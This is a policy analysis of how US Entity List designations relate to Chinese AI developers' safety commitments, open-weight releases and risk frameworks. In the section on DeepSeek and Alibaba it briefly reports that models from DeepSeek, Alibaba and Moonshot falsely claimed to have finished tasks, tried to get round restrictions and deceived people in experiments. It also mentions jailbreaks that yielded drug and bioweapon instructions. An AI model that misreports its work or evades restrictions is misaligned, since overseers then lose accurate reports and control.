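In July 2026, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, who is also a professor at Tsinghua University, defended open release in a memo to staff. According to a report in Business Standard by Bloomberg News, which reviewed the memo, he argued that advanced AI should remain broadly accessible and that real security comes from wide participation, sharing and oversight rather than technological barriers. He cited the release of GLM-5.2, which anyone may download and use commercially, as an example of this approach.

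This is a serious argument about safety. If only a few companies control the strongest models, outsiders must trust those companies' claims and depend on their decisions about access. Tang's concern had a concrete basis, since Anthropic bans Chinese developers from using its products and had recently curtailed access to some of its models at the US government's request. Open weights also let defenders and independent researchers examine a model without permission. CAISI's assessment, for example, benefited from this openness.

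Openness also gives attackers the model, so Tang's argument works much better for some risks than for others. If a model helps people find software flaws, wide access may let defenders fix many of them before criminals exploit them. If it helps someone make a pathogen, there may be no comparable fix, and one malicious user could do immense harm even if everyone else uses the model responsibly.

In Seoul, Zhipu promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep severe risks below its thresholds. That promise does not prohibit open release, since a developer can publish a model's weights after testing it and finding its risks acceptable even with the safeguards removed. But the promise does require a point at which the developer would stop. The reported parts of Tang's memo describe pursuing greater intelligence while making it "as open and widely accessible as possible", and they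 mention no such point.

An open model could be more useful to a criminal than a slightly stronger closed one, because providers of closed models can block accounts, monitor requests and change safeguards later. A supporter of open release could still argue that GLM-5.2 adds little danger because stronger closed models already exist, which is a sensible consideration when setting a threshold. Zhipu would need to compare GLM-5.2 with those models, and it has not published such a comparison.

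It is impossible to determine whether GLM-5.2 broke the Seoul promise, because Zhipu has never said which risks it would find intolerable. The question may become more pressing, because Tang also told staff that the company would spend the next two years on long tasks, autonomous agents and fully self-training models rather than on short-term profits. Self-training models could make it harder for people to keep control, and loss of control is one of the main dangers that safety frameworks address.

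The memo is limited evidence of Zhipu's safety policy because Tang wrote it for employees and only parts of it are public. It also followed reports that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to leading Chinese models, so his statement that Zhipu was founded on the principle that AI should serve national strategic purposes may have been meant to reassure officials as much as to inspire staff.

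Tang's position can also be explained without the listing. DeepSeek and Alibaba have also released leading models openly, which has helped them gain users around the world. Despite Tang's enthusiasm for openness, Zhipu may not always release weights at once. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company held back the weights of its next model for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners.

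## Huawei, SenseTime and other organisations on the Entity List

Six of the 17 companies that signed the Chinese Commitments in December 2024 were already on the Entity List: Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, 360 and 4Paradigm. All six have been under the restrictions longer than Zhipu, so they give some idea of what a Chinese AI company does after years to adjust.

### When and why the United States listed them

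Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment, phones and chips, was the first of these organisations to be listed, in May 2019. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) gives as the reason a 13-count US indictment that accused Huawei of, among other things, supplying Iran with American goods, technology and banking services without a licence. BIS also listed 68 Huawei affiliates by name at the same time, because it expected Huawei to use them to get round the restrictions.

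In October 2019 BIS listed SenseTime and Megvii, which specialise in computer vision, and iFlytek, which specialises in speech recognition. They were among 28 organisations added together, of which eight were companies and 20 were the public security bureau of Xinjiang and its subordinate bodies. In BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the End-User Review Committee linked all 28 to mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. It accused the companies of enabling these abuses but did not explain what each one had done.

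The security company 360 followed in June 2020. According to BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), the committee saw a significant risk that 360 would become involved in buying goods and technology for military use in China, but did not claim that it had already done so. The committee went further with 4Paradigm, which sells AI software to businesses. In BIS's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023), it found that 4Paradigm had acquired or tried to acquire American items to support China's military modernisation.

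| Company | Listed from | Stated reason | Years on the list when it signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 16 May 2019 | Alleged breaches of US sanctions on Iran | 5.6 |
| SenseTime | 9 October 2019 | Repression and surveillance in Xinjiang | 5.2 |
| Megvii | 9 October 2019 | Repression and surveillance in Xinjiang | 5.2 |
| iFlytek | 9 October 2019 | Repression and surveillance in Xinjiang | 5.2 |
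| 360 | 5 June 2020 | Risk of buying for military use | 4.6 |
| 4Paradigm | 2 March 2023 | Acquiring US items for military modernisation | 1.8 |

None of these reasons concerns how safely a company builds its AI models. The terms are close to Zhipu's, except that BIS reviews a few items for the Xinjiang group case by case, such as some protective equipment against chemical and biological agents. 4Paradigm also has the "Footnote 4" designation, which Zhipu lacks, so on paper it was under tighter restrictions when it signed than Zhipu is now.

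### Did the listed companies themselves sign?

The names on the Entity List do not always match those on the pledge. Huawei Technologies Co., Ltd. appears identically on both. The names of Megvii, iFlytek and 4Paradigm differ slightly, but there is little doubt that they are the same businesses.

360 is probably on the Entity List, but under a different name. The China AI Industry Alliance names the signatory as 360 Security Technology, while BIS listed Qihoo 360 Technology, with one entry in China and one in the United Kingdom. PolicyRisk's *Pentagon Flags Qihoo 360 and UAV Firms as China Military Ties* (2026), an automated summary of the Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies, gives the name as "360 Security Technology, Inc. (Qihoo 360)", so the Pentagon apparently regards the two names as one business.

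SenseTime is the difficult case. When it prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong in 2021, it told investors that the restrictions applied to only one subsidiary, Beijing SenseTime. Bloomberg's *Blacklisted China AI Firm Says Just One Unit Subject to Sanction* reported that SenseTime relied on a legal opinion from the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, and noted that this interpretation was narrower than most people had understood. A different subsidiary, based in Shanghai, signed the Chinese Commitments three years later.

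The wording of the entry leaves room for SenseTime's interpretation. BIS had named Huawei's affiliates one by one, but for SenseTime it wrote only "Sense Time" and gave a single address in Beijing. SenseTime's prospectus describes the main business of its Beijing and Shanghai subsidiaries identically, as selling software and related services. Axios' *Scoop* (2021) reported that the Beijing company owned 68 of the 100 patents that SenseTime considered material to its business, and that it was unclear which parts of the business belonged to which subsidiary. When Axios asked about SenseTime's interpretation, the Commerce Department neither confirmed nor rejected it, but replied that it continually reviews whether to add more parties to the list.

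The suspended 50 per cent rule would not necessarily settle the matter either, because Shanghai SenseTime is a sister company of Beijing SenseTime, not its subsidiary.

#### Counting the listed signatories

If a signatory counts as listed whenever BIS has listed a main company in its group, six of the 17 (35 per cent) were listed on the day they signed. Zhipu's listing three weeks later made it seven (41 per cent). Excluding SenseTime, because the signatory was its Shanghai subsidiary, lowers the figures to five (29 per cent) and six (35 per cent). These are minimum counts, since other signatories may have subsidiaries on the list. The broader definition is more useful for judging willingness, because the same managers presumably decide safety policy for the whole group.

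More than a third of the signatories were on the Entity List, and most of those had been listed for over four years, so listing does not stop a company from signing a domestic pledge. But this pledge required little of its signatories, and a ministry's think tank backed it. A listed company also depends more on domestic customers and official goodwill than one that can buy freely abroad, so being listed may have made a domestic pledge more attractive.

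### Signing at home but not abroad

Twenty companies had signed the Seoul Commitments by late 2025, but none of the six organisations had. The six may have made narrower promises to foreign partners, but the Seoul Commitments are the obvious test because they address severe risks and Chinese companies could join them.

This is weak evidence that listing had an effect, because the numbers are very small. Three of the other 11 signatories of the Chinese pledge also signed in Seoul or joined later: Zhipu, before it was listed, and MiniMax and 01.AI. If those three signatures had fallen at random among the 17 companies, the chance that none went to the six listed ones would be 11/17 × 10/16 × 9/15, or about 24 per cent.

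The kind of company matters more than whether it was listed. Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI and DeepSeek are all start-ups that build large language models, and all but DeepSeek signed in Seoul. The remaining 13 signatories are established technology groups, telecoms operators and older AI companies. Six of them were listed and seven, including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, were not known to be. None of the 13 signed in Seoul, whether listed or not.

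This comparison can't rule out that being listed affected whether companies signed. Perhaps Huawei would have signed if it had never been listed, while Alibaba stayed away for unrelated reasons. The organisers may also have hesitated to invite companies that the US government accuses of enabling repression in Xinjiang. None of the six has a record from before its listing that could show whether listing made a difference.

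#### What Huawei and SenseTime have published

There is little evidence that Huawei or SenseTime has set public limits on frontier risk. Neither appears in METR's collection of safety frameworks. CAICT did not name the companies that disclosed safety practices to it in July 2025, so either may have been among them.

When SenseTime was listed, it said it was "deeply disappointed" and had been developing a code of ethics to ensure that people use its technology responsibly. Zhipu's promise of the "highest safety standards" five years later served much the same purpose. A company accused of misconduct has an obvious reason to talk about ethics, so this slightly supports the idea that suspicion makes good conduct more valuable. However, SenseTime said it was already working on the code, and a code about how customers use cameras and software is very different from a threshold for biological weapons.

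Huawei and SenseTime thus look much like the unlisted Chinese technology groups, with a domestic signature and no known safety framework.

### How Huawei's listing disrupted technical standards

The clearest precedent for a chilling effect comes from telecoms. For phones and networks from different manufacturers to work together, engineers from competing companies have to agree on common technical standards in standards bodies. There they propose designs, explain why the designs work and criticise each other's drafts. By 2019 Huawei was taking part in many of these bodies, and anyone who wanted to influence 5G had to attend meetings with it.

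After the US added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019, it became legally risky for Americans to explain unpublished designs at standards meetings that included Huawei's engineers, because doing so could count as exporting technology to a listed company. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2020) wrote that the restrictions prohibited the sharing of US-developed technology with Huawei in standards bodies. A US company could apply for a licence, but officials would probably refuse it. Otherwise, the company could keep its explanations vague or stay away from the meetings.

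Huawei's engineers did not have this problem, because they could present Huawei's own technology without exporting anything to a listed company. The listing therefore held back the American participants and left Huawei with fewer people to argue against. Baker McKenzie's *US Commerce Department Authorizes the Release of Certain Technologies* quotes a statement from a year later in which the Commerce Department still described Huawei's participation in standards organisations as "pervasive".

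Evidence that Huawei's listing discouraged Americans from taking part in standards work comes from officials and from lawyers who advise exporters. BIS wrote in its *Authorization of Certain Items to Entities on the Entity List* that it had received questions about how the export rules applied to standards work. Winston & Strawn wrote in *Commerce Permits Sharing of Controlled Technology with Huawei* (2020) that the listing caused difficulty because Huawei belonged to so many standards organisations. Neither source includes a count of the meetings Americans missed or the proposals they withheld, so the size of the effect is unknown. But BIS later changed its rules twice, which suggests that the problem was real.

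#### The rules of 2020 and 2022

BIS (2020) made the first change in June 2020, 13 months after the listing. It rewrote the 93 entries that by then covered Huawei and 114 affiliates so that companies could release certain technology to them without a licence, provided the purpose was to help develop or revise a standard in a standards organisation. In its summary, reprinted in Customs Info's *FR Alert* (2020), BIS wrote that American companies had to be able to work in these bodies so that US proposals would get full consideration, which it considered important to the country's technological leadership.

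Comments on the new rule showed that US industry was still uncertain despite the exemption, Baker McKenzie later reported. The exemption also applied only to Huawei. In September 2022, BIS extended it to every organisation on the Entity List and included some software. Until then, almost three years after SenseTime and iFlytek were listed, it had not covered American engineers who worked with those companies in standards bodies. According to Duffy's *US Commerce Department Authorizes Release of Certain Technology and Software*, technology and telecoms companies had asked for the change.

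Entity listings could also make universities wary. On the day SenseTime's listing took effect, Bloomberg reported that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was reviewing a joint project with the company because of the listing, according to the trade publication WorldECR (2019). A review does not necessarily end a project, and this one may not have been mainly about export law, since the accusations about Xinjiang gave the university good reason to reconsider the partnership even if all the work was legal.

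### Would joint safety testing suffer in the same way?

The same mechanism could affect safety testing wherever one side has to share something unpublished. Suppose an American laboratory and Huawei agree to test whether their models would help someone carry out a cyberattack. Running a public benchmark on Huawei's model needs no BIS licence. But if the American laboratory finds a new way to get past the model's safeguards, Huawei needs to know how it works in order to fix the weakness. Explaining an unpublished technique could count as exporting technology to a listed company, so this is the step most likely to need a licence.

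The 2022 rule would help only a little. Two companies testing their models in private would probably not be developing a standard. Even if they were drafting a common test procedure in a recognised standards body, the exemption covers only lightly controlled software and technology and some cryptography, according to BIS, and other export controls may still apply. The law firm Wiley notes in *Commerce Revises Export Rules on Entity List Companies* that the exemption excludes cryptanalytic items, which are tools for breaking encryption. A serious test of a model's cyber abilities might well involve such tools.

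Standards work also usually produces a public document, but some safety tests lose their value once published. A developer that has seen the questions can train its model to pass. Questions about dangerous pathogens could also help people who want to cause harm. The exemption for standards depends on publication, so testers could perhaps use it to share the general procedure but not the confidential questions.

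There is also less political pressure to exempt AI safety work. In 5G, American companies lost influence over a huge market when they stayed out of standards meetings, and their industry groups pressed BIS for a solution. Few companies lose money when a joint safety test doesn't happen. The US government also has less need to make cooperation easier because it can test a Chinese open-weight model without asking its developer, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. A chill on safety testing could therefore easily last longer than the one in telecoms. There is no sign so far that BIS has considered a similar exemption for AI safety.

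Still, BIS permitted useful work with listed companies without removing any from the list. It could in principle write a rule that lets American testers report dangerous flaws to a listed developer, which would reveal little of military value if the rule were narrow enough. The objection is that a detailed account of how a model fails can also teach its developer how to make it more capable. Officials would have to decide which findings a developer needs to fix a flaw, which is harder than deciding whether someone is attending a standards meeting.

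The telecoms case provides evidence about a listed company's partners but very little about the company's own willingness, since Huawei kept attending.

### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) might offer a more direct test. This research institute hosted international dialogues on AI safety, so it had foreign contacts to lose, and it was added to the Entity List recently enough to have a record from before and after the listing.

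BIS listed BAAI on 25 March 2025, just under ten weeks after Zhipu. In BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the committee found that BAAI and another Beijing organisation, Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, had acquired or tried to acquire American items in support of China's military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips "for defense purposes". The committee named no military customer or project, but it alleged that BAAI had sought American items, which it had not alleged about Zhipu. BAAI's entry has the same presumption of denial as Zhipu's and also has the Footnote 4 designation.

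The listing was part of a broader move against Chinese computing. The same rule added ten other organisations: six subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur and four companies that BIS linked to Chinese supercomputers. BIS announced 80 additions from several countries that day in *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). The announcement came two months into the Trump administration, and Zhipu's had come in the last days of the Biden administration. The two parties therefore seem to agree that leading Chinese AI organisations can belong on the list.

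BAAI criticised the decision within about a week, urging BIS to reverse it and calling AI "a shared resource for humanity", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese AI Academy Asks to Be Removed From Entity List* (2025). The phrase suggests that BAAI wants to keep its foreign partners, though it would also be natural to write this when asking for removal.

It is unclear whether BAAI kept them. No one seems to have published a count of its safety meetings, their foreign participants or its safety research before and after March 2025. Without one, BAAI's case can't show whether listing has an effect.

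If the listing made foreigners wary of BAAI, its private workshops should have lost participants while its open events, which carry less legal risk, continued much as before. American researchers should also have dropped out faster than Europeans, although Europeans need a licence too if they pass American technology to BAAI.

Even if attendance fell, the listing might not be the cause. Some dialogues may have moved to CnAISDA because it was the new official channel, launched the month before BIS listed BAAI. Relations between the two governments also affect who travels to Beijing. The fairest comparison would be with an unlisted Chinese institute that held similar meetings over the same period.

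## MiniMax, 01.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba as a comparison

MiniMax, 01.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba are the closest comparisons for how Zhipu might have behaved if the United States had not put it on the Entity List. MiniMax and 01.AI are start-ups that, like Zhipu, signed the Seoul Commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed only the Chinese Commitments, but they compete with Zhipu in making leading open-weight models. None of the four was known to be on the Entity List when Zhipu was added in January 2025. Two of them have since had serious trouble with US lists too.

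### Where the four companies stand on US lists

The table gives each company's position up to December 2026.

| Company | Entity List | Pentagon list of Chinese military companies |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Not known to be listed | No known designation |
| 01.AI | Not known to be listed | No known designation |
| DeepSeek | Approved for listing in 2025, but no known entry | No known designation; US lawmakers asked for one in December 2025 |
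| Alibaba | One Singapore subsidiary listed on 23 November 2026; parent not known to be listed | Named on 13 February 2026 in a notice that the Pentagon withdrew; designated on 8 June 2026 |

Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* noted in March 2025 that BIS had left DeepSeek out when it added 80 organisations, including BAAI, to the Entity List. The interagency committee approved DeepSeek for listing that year, but BIS had not published an entry by June 2026, and there is no sign that it has since. The Straits Times reported that at least 75 Chinese organisations in chipmaking and AI modelling were in the same position.

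In December 2025, members of Congress also urged the Pentagon to designate DeepSeek, the phone maker Xiaomi and the display maker BOE, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US adds Alibaba and others to list of firms* (2026). The June 2026 notice includes BOE but has no entry under DeepSeek's name.

#### Alibaba and the Pentagon

The Pentagon named Alibaba in an updated 1260H list on 13 February 2026, withdrew that list, and named the company again in June. The second version was almost identical, except that two memory-chip makers stayed on it, according to DLA Piper (2026). Alibaba was one of 17 companies that received new stand-alone entries, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026).

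The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) describes Alibaba in two sentences as indirectly affiliated with the commission that manages China's state-owned assets, and as a contributor to "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of putting civilian technology to military use, because of an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The notice does not explain either affiliation. In a statement quoted by CBS News' *Pentagon adds Alibaba, others to list of Chinese companies*, Alibaba denied being a military company or part of any such strategy, and it sued the US government the same month.

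The ministry also oversees CAICT, the think tank that drafted the Chinese Commitments. The notice does not suggest that signing the commitments counts as an affiliation. But a Chinese company's lawyers could reasonably ask whether US officials might use a close relationship with the ministry's safety bodies against the company. If the lawyers had that concern, fear of designation would discourage domestic safety work as well as work with foreigners.

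Designation also bars the Pentagon from contracting with companies that use a designated company's lobbyists, according to WilmerHale. On 26 October 2026 a federal judge ordered the government not to apply this ban in Alibaba's case while the lawsuit continues. The order left Alibaba on the list, The Straits Times reported.

#### An Alibaba subsidiary joins the Entity List

On 23 November 2026 BIS listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that belongs to Alibaba. It also listed Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips to China, and five businesses connected to Megaspeed. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that BIS cited a "significant risk" that all seven were or would become involved in sending advanced chips to unauthorised users.

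The specific findings against Apex are unclear. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* reported that Apex had provided Megaspeed with millions of dollars in capital, and that Alibaba had an arrangement to use chips remotely through Megaspeed. Washington had allowed such rentals for years. The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* described company records showing that one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries pledged equipment to Apex as security in June 2024. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips and promised to fight the listing through every legal avenue.

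This may be the first time Washington has used the Entity List against a unit of Alibaba. Hindustan Times reports that the Trump administration had earlier considered restricting the group's cloud business but dropped the idea. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing would stop the companies from buying AI chips, because BIS had left out the usual footnote on foreign-made goods. BIS replied that other rules already cover those chips.

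Apex's listing does not put Alibaba on the Entity List. The suspended 50 per cent rule would not change that, because it would extend restrictions to a listed company's subsidiaries, not to its parent. Apex was listed more than five months after the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its latest index, so the listing can't explain the institute's findings on Alibaba's safety work.

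### Why a threatened company is a poor comparison

The comparison is meant to show what Zhipu would have done without pressure from the Entity List. DeepSeek is imperfect for this purpose because fear of being listed has put it under some of that pressure too. It is hard to say when that pressure began. The committee's approval became public only in June 2026, but a US official had accused DeepSeek of helping China's military the year before, and its managers could guess that a listing might follow.

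It is also unclear how fear of being listed would change a company's behaviour. The company might avoid foreign organisations and publish less, to give US officials less material to use against it. DeepSeek would then look more like Zhipu, and the comparison would hide any harm that listing did to Zhipu's safety work. Or the company might publish more, hoping to look responsible. The comparison would then exaggerate the harm, because part of the difference between the two companies would come from DeepSeek's extra effort.

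Alibaba's problem is instead its Pentagon designation, which does not forbid anyone to test a model with the company but may make American laboratories reluctant to do so. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all begun to seek defence partnerships, so they have government business to protect. The designation could make partners wary of Alibaba in the same way that the Entity List might make them wary of Zhipu.

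Several other signatories have the same problem as Alibaba. Seven of the established companies that signed the Chinese Commitments were not known to be on the Entity List. Four of them belong to groups named in the Pentagon's June 2026 notice: Alibaba, Baidu, China Mobile and China Telecom. A fifth, Tencent, was already on the Pentagon's list in February, according to Free Malaysia Today. Few of China's large technology groups are free of suspicion in Washington, so "unlisted" describes only a company's status under the export rules.

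MiniMax and 01.AI are the better comparison. Both are Chinese start-ups that build language models and signed the same international text, and no US agency is known to have acted against either. The comparison is still imperfect, because most of the companies awaiting publication have not been named and could include one or both, and because Zhipu's listing was a warning to any start-up in the same business.

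### MiniMax and 01.AI sign, three weeks after Zhipu's listing

The two signatures became public on 7 February 2025, when the UK government updated its document on the Seoul Commitments. MLex (2025) reported the change that day, three days before the Paris summit began and 22 days after Zhipu's listing took effect.

The date the two companies agreed is not public, and the British technology ministry did not respond to MLex's request for comment. Singer, writing on 28 January, still counted Zhipu as the only Chinese signatory and hoped that others would join in Paris. Neither company had probably announced its decision before the listing, though either could have made it by then.

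If the two companies agreed after 15 January, when BIS announced Zhipu's listing, they signed knowing that the only Chinese signatory had just been put on the Entity List. That would be good evidence that the listing did not deter them. If they agreed earlier, perhaps in December, the evidence is weaker but still useful, because both had about three weeks after the announcement to ask the British government to leave their names off, and neither appears to have been left off. However, withdrawing from an agreement is more awkward than declining to join, so a company might have gone through with a signature it would no longer have offered.

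The second possibility seems somewhat more likely, because three weeks, including the Chinese New Year holiday, is a short time to get such a promise past lawyers and senior managers. But start-ups can move quickly, and the approaching summit gave both companies a reason to hurry.

In either case, other companies could have been considering the Seoul Commitments and dropped the idea without leaving a trace after Zhipu was added to the Entity List.

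Little evidence explains why MiniMax and 01.AI joined and larger companies did not. MLex describes MiniMax as a developer of multimodal models and character-based chatbots, and 01.AI as a specialist in open-source language models. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded 01.AI, had been an executive at Google and Microsoft, so a commitment shared with those companies may have felt more familiar to him. Alibaba and Tencent never made the commitment themselves, but they had invested in both MiniMax and Zhipu and evidently did not prevent either from making it.

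#### Three Chinese signatories, no published framework

MiniMax and 01.AI had almost no time to meet the original deadline for a safety framework, so it would be unfair to hold them to it. But they had had nine months by November 2025, when METR still listed both among the signatories that had not published one. By METR's December count, the other two late signatories, Magic and Nvidia, had published frameworks, but MiniMax and 01.AI still had not.

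Eight of the 20 signatories of the Seoul Commitments failed to publish a framework by the end of 2025, including all three Chinese signatories. If the eight had been selected at random, the chance of including all three Chinese companies would be 8/20 × 7/19 × 6/18, or about 5 per cent. Something about Chinese signatories may therefore make publication less likely, such as a closer relationship with regulators at home or smaller safety teams. Being on the Entity List can't be the shared factor, because only Zhipu was listed.

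This comparison has a serious weakness. MiniMax and 01.AI were not on the Entity List and published nothing, which suggests that Zhipu was unlikely to publish even if it had not been listed. The lack of a difference could mean that the listing had no effect on Zhipu, or that it removed an interest that was never strong enough to produce a document. If MiniMax had published thresholds in the summer of 2025 and Zhipu had not, the listing would have been an obvious possible explanation.

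There is no confirmed case of MiniMax or 01.AI publishing a test of its models for loss of control or for help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks. METR's list does not rule out such tests, because it covers safety frameworks and not individual test results. MiniMax prepared to sell shares to the public at about the same time as Zhipu, and a prospectus or a model's technical report could contain such results, though a prospectus would be an odd place for them because it is meant to warn investors about financial risks.

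### What DeepSeek and Alibaba disclose about severe risks

DeepSeek and Alibaba never promised to publish a framework, and neither had done so by June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence. The institute's reviewers gave DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu failing grades for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, trials of how much a model helps people, and testing by outsiders. Zhipu's listing therefore didn't leave it visibly behind its unlisted competitors in that category.

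The reviewers found more to praise at Alibaba than at DeepSeek. They credited Alibaba's cloud business with having one team that builds safety into the Qwen models and another that handles security for the company. They also found it more open than its peers about misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to pursue something other than what its developers intended. A company concerned only with Chinese content rules would have little reason to report on misalignment, which is one of the more speculative dangers. DeepSeek was one of three companies in the index for which the Future of Life Institute recorded no progress.

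The companies describe their own work in general terms. According to Mint, DeepSeek says it carries out safety assessments and red-teaming throughout development and uses safety data in training. In its guidance for AI agents, DeepSeek recommends limiting their permissions, isolating complex tasks and requiring a person to approve significant actions. Alibaba's principles for Qwen include reliability, privacy and human oversight.

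DeepSeek's advice on agents is useful because an agent that must ask before deleting files or sending money can do less damage. But the advice only works if the person running the agent follows it, and a malicious user won't. Mint's account gives no test design or results for either company, such as how many dangerous tasks a model attempted, how often it succeeded, or what score would have delayed its release. Without these details, "safety assessment" could mean a serious biological uplift trial or the political and content questions that Chinese regulators require.

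Outside tests are another reason to want more detail. Singer noted in January 2025 that an early DeepSeek model was easy to jailbreak and had reportedly given a user a recipe for methamphetamine. This shows weak safeguards, but it doesn't show that the model would help someone cause a catastrophe, because recipes for illegal drugs are much less dangerous than pathogens. More recently, Mint reported that in controlled experiments, models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot falsely claimed to have finished tasks, tried to get round restrictions and deceived people.

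Moonshot was not one of the first signatories of the Chinese Commitments and did not join the Seoul Commitments. It still began a review when researchers got its Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons. This suggests that bad publicity can prompt a company to act even if it has made no such pledge, although a review after a model's release is a poor substitute for testing beforehand.

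#### Why they stayed out of the Seoul Commitments

Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is known to have explained why it did not sign, and Singer does not say whether the organisers approached them before the summit. Alibaba was an obvious candidate by May 2024. DeepSeek may not have been, since Singer describes it as little known until a release made it famous in January 2025. It could be missing from the original 16 signatories because nobody asked it to sign.

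That explanation does not work for February 2025, when MiniMax and 01.AI joined. By then DeepSeek was the world's best-known Chinese AI company, and Premier Li Qiang had invited its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report. A company receiving that much official attention might hesitate to accept foreign red lines, but this is a guess based on Singer's account of Chinese policy, not a reason DeepSeek has given.

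Alibaba's absence is more useful for judging the effect of listing. Alibaba did not sign the commitments in May 2024, although it was not known to be on either US list and no Chinese signatory had yet been listed as a warning. Large Chinese companies therefore had reasons not to sign that were unrelated to Zhipu's later listing, and those reasons are enough to explain their continued absence.

### Chinese companies in Paris, the EU code and Delhi

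Apparently, no more Chinese developers signed the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit. All 20 companies on METR's November 2025 list of signatories had joined by 7 February, so no company joined at the summit or in the nine months after it.

On the day the two Chinese signatures became public, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, launched a separate tool that lets developers report their safety work under a code of conduct agreed by the G7 governments. MLex named OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Google as supporters. It named no Chinese company, which is unsurprising because China belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7.

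The only Chinese companies to join the Seoul Commitments after January 2025 were therefore ones not on the Entity List. This would fit with listing putting companies off, but nearly all unlisted Chinese companies stayed out as well. Zhipu had already signed, so it could only remain a signatory or withdraw in protest at its listing. METR still counted it as a signatory ten months after the listing, though remaining one takes little effort.

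Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba had all not signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI by December 2025, so it shows even less sign of a difference. A missing signature is also harder to interpret here than in the Seoul commitments, because a developer that earns most of its money in China may see no use for a guide to European law. Even Meta, which has a very large European business, had not signed.

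It is unclear whether any Chinese developer, on the Entity List or not, made a safety commitment at the Delhi summit in February 2026. The summit does not seem to have produced a successor to the Seoul Commitments that evaluators consider important. When the Future of Life Institute graded companies on their voluntary commitments five months later, it considered the Seoul text, the EU code, the G7 reporting scheme, its own survey and the statement on superintelligence, but nothing from Delhi.

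## The risk framework of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025, during the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The framework is detailed and sets red lines. Unlike the Chinese Commitments, it specifies a level of risk at which a developer should stop. No signatory of the Seoul Commitments wrote the original version. The two organisations released version 2.0 in July 2026.

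In November 2026, 22 months after Zhipu was added to the Entity List, Zhipu and Concordia AI published a companion framework for open-weight models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026). This is the closest any Chinese signatory of the Seoul Commitments is known to have come to publishing a safety framework. Whether it fulfils Zhipu's Seoul commitment depends on whether Zhipu is required to follow it.

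### The two organisations

Shanghai AI Laboratory is a founding member of CnAISDA, the Chinese AI safety network. Its director, Zhou Bowen, took part in a 2024 safety forum that Concordia AI hosted in Shanghai, so the two organisations had been in contact well before they published the framework. Concordia AI describes itself as an independent social enterprise. It publishes much of the English-language commentary on Chinese AI safety, but it has a stake in this project.

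Shanghai AI Laboratory was probably not on the Entity List in October 2025. That month, Elmgren and colleagues described BAAI's listing as a stumbling block for exchanges between the United States and China and predicted that it would have a chilling effect. They discussed Shanghai AI Laboratory in the same article but did not mention a listing, which would have been a strange omission if the laboratory had been listed. Its status since then is unconfirmed on both the Entity List and the Pentagon's list.

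### From a threat to a decision

The framework has six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing a model, evaluating the result, reducing the risk and governing the whole process. AI45Lab's project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, sorts the risks into four domains: deliberate misuse, loss of human control, accidents in critical infrastructure, and systemic risks that arise when society adapts badly to widespread AI.

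Under the framework, a developer analyses a threat by identifying the deployment environment (where someone would use the model), the threat source (who or what could cause the harm) and the enabling capability (which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible). A model that is harmless in one combination of these can be dangerous in another. For example, the ability to find software flaws is more dangerous if criminals can use the model without anyone watching.

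In the framework, a red line is an unacceptable outcome. A yellow line is an early warning, usually a concrete threat scenario that could lead to such an outcome. Version 2.0 has red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The lines divide models into three zones, and the companion document adapts the consequences of each zone for open-weight models.

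| Zone | Frontier models in general | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Full release, if the risk stays acceptable even after someone maliciously retrains the model |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards, authorisation and controlled deployment | Staged or restricted release, for example to vetted researchers or only through an online service |
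| Red | Suspension of development, deployment or both until the risk falls | Suspension or postponement of the release until a new evaluation |

#### Cyberattacks as an example

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the first report of test results under the framework, distinguishes two ways a model could contribute to a cyberattack. The model could help a human attacker work faster or attempt something beyond their skill, or it could carry out the whole attack itself.

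They then described possible combinations of environment, attacker and model ability. The environment could be a criminal group's anonymous servers, a large network of hijacked computers or a state's secret operation. The attacker could be someone who wants to attack many targets cheaply, a skilled intruder or a government-backed group. The model would need specialist knowledge of security as well as general skill in coding, reasoning and using tools.

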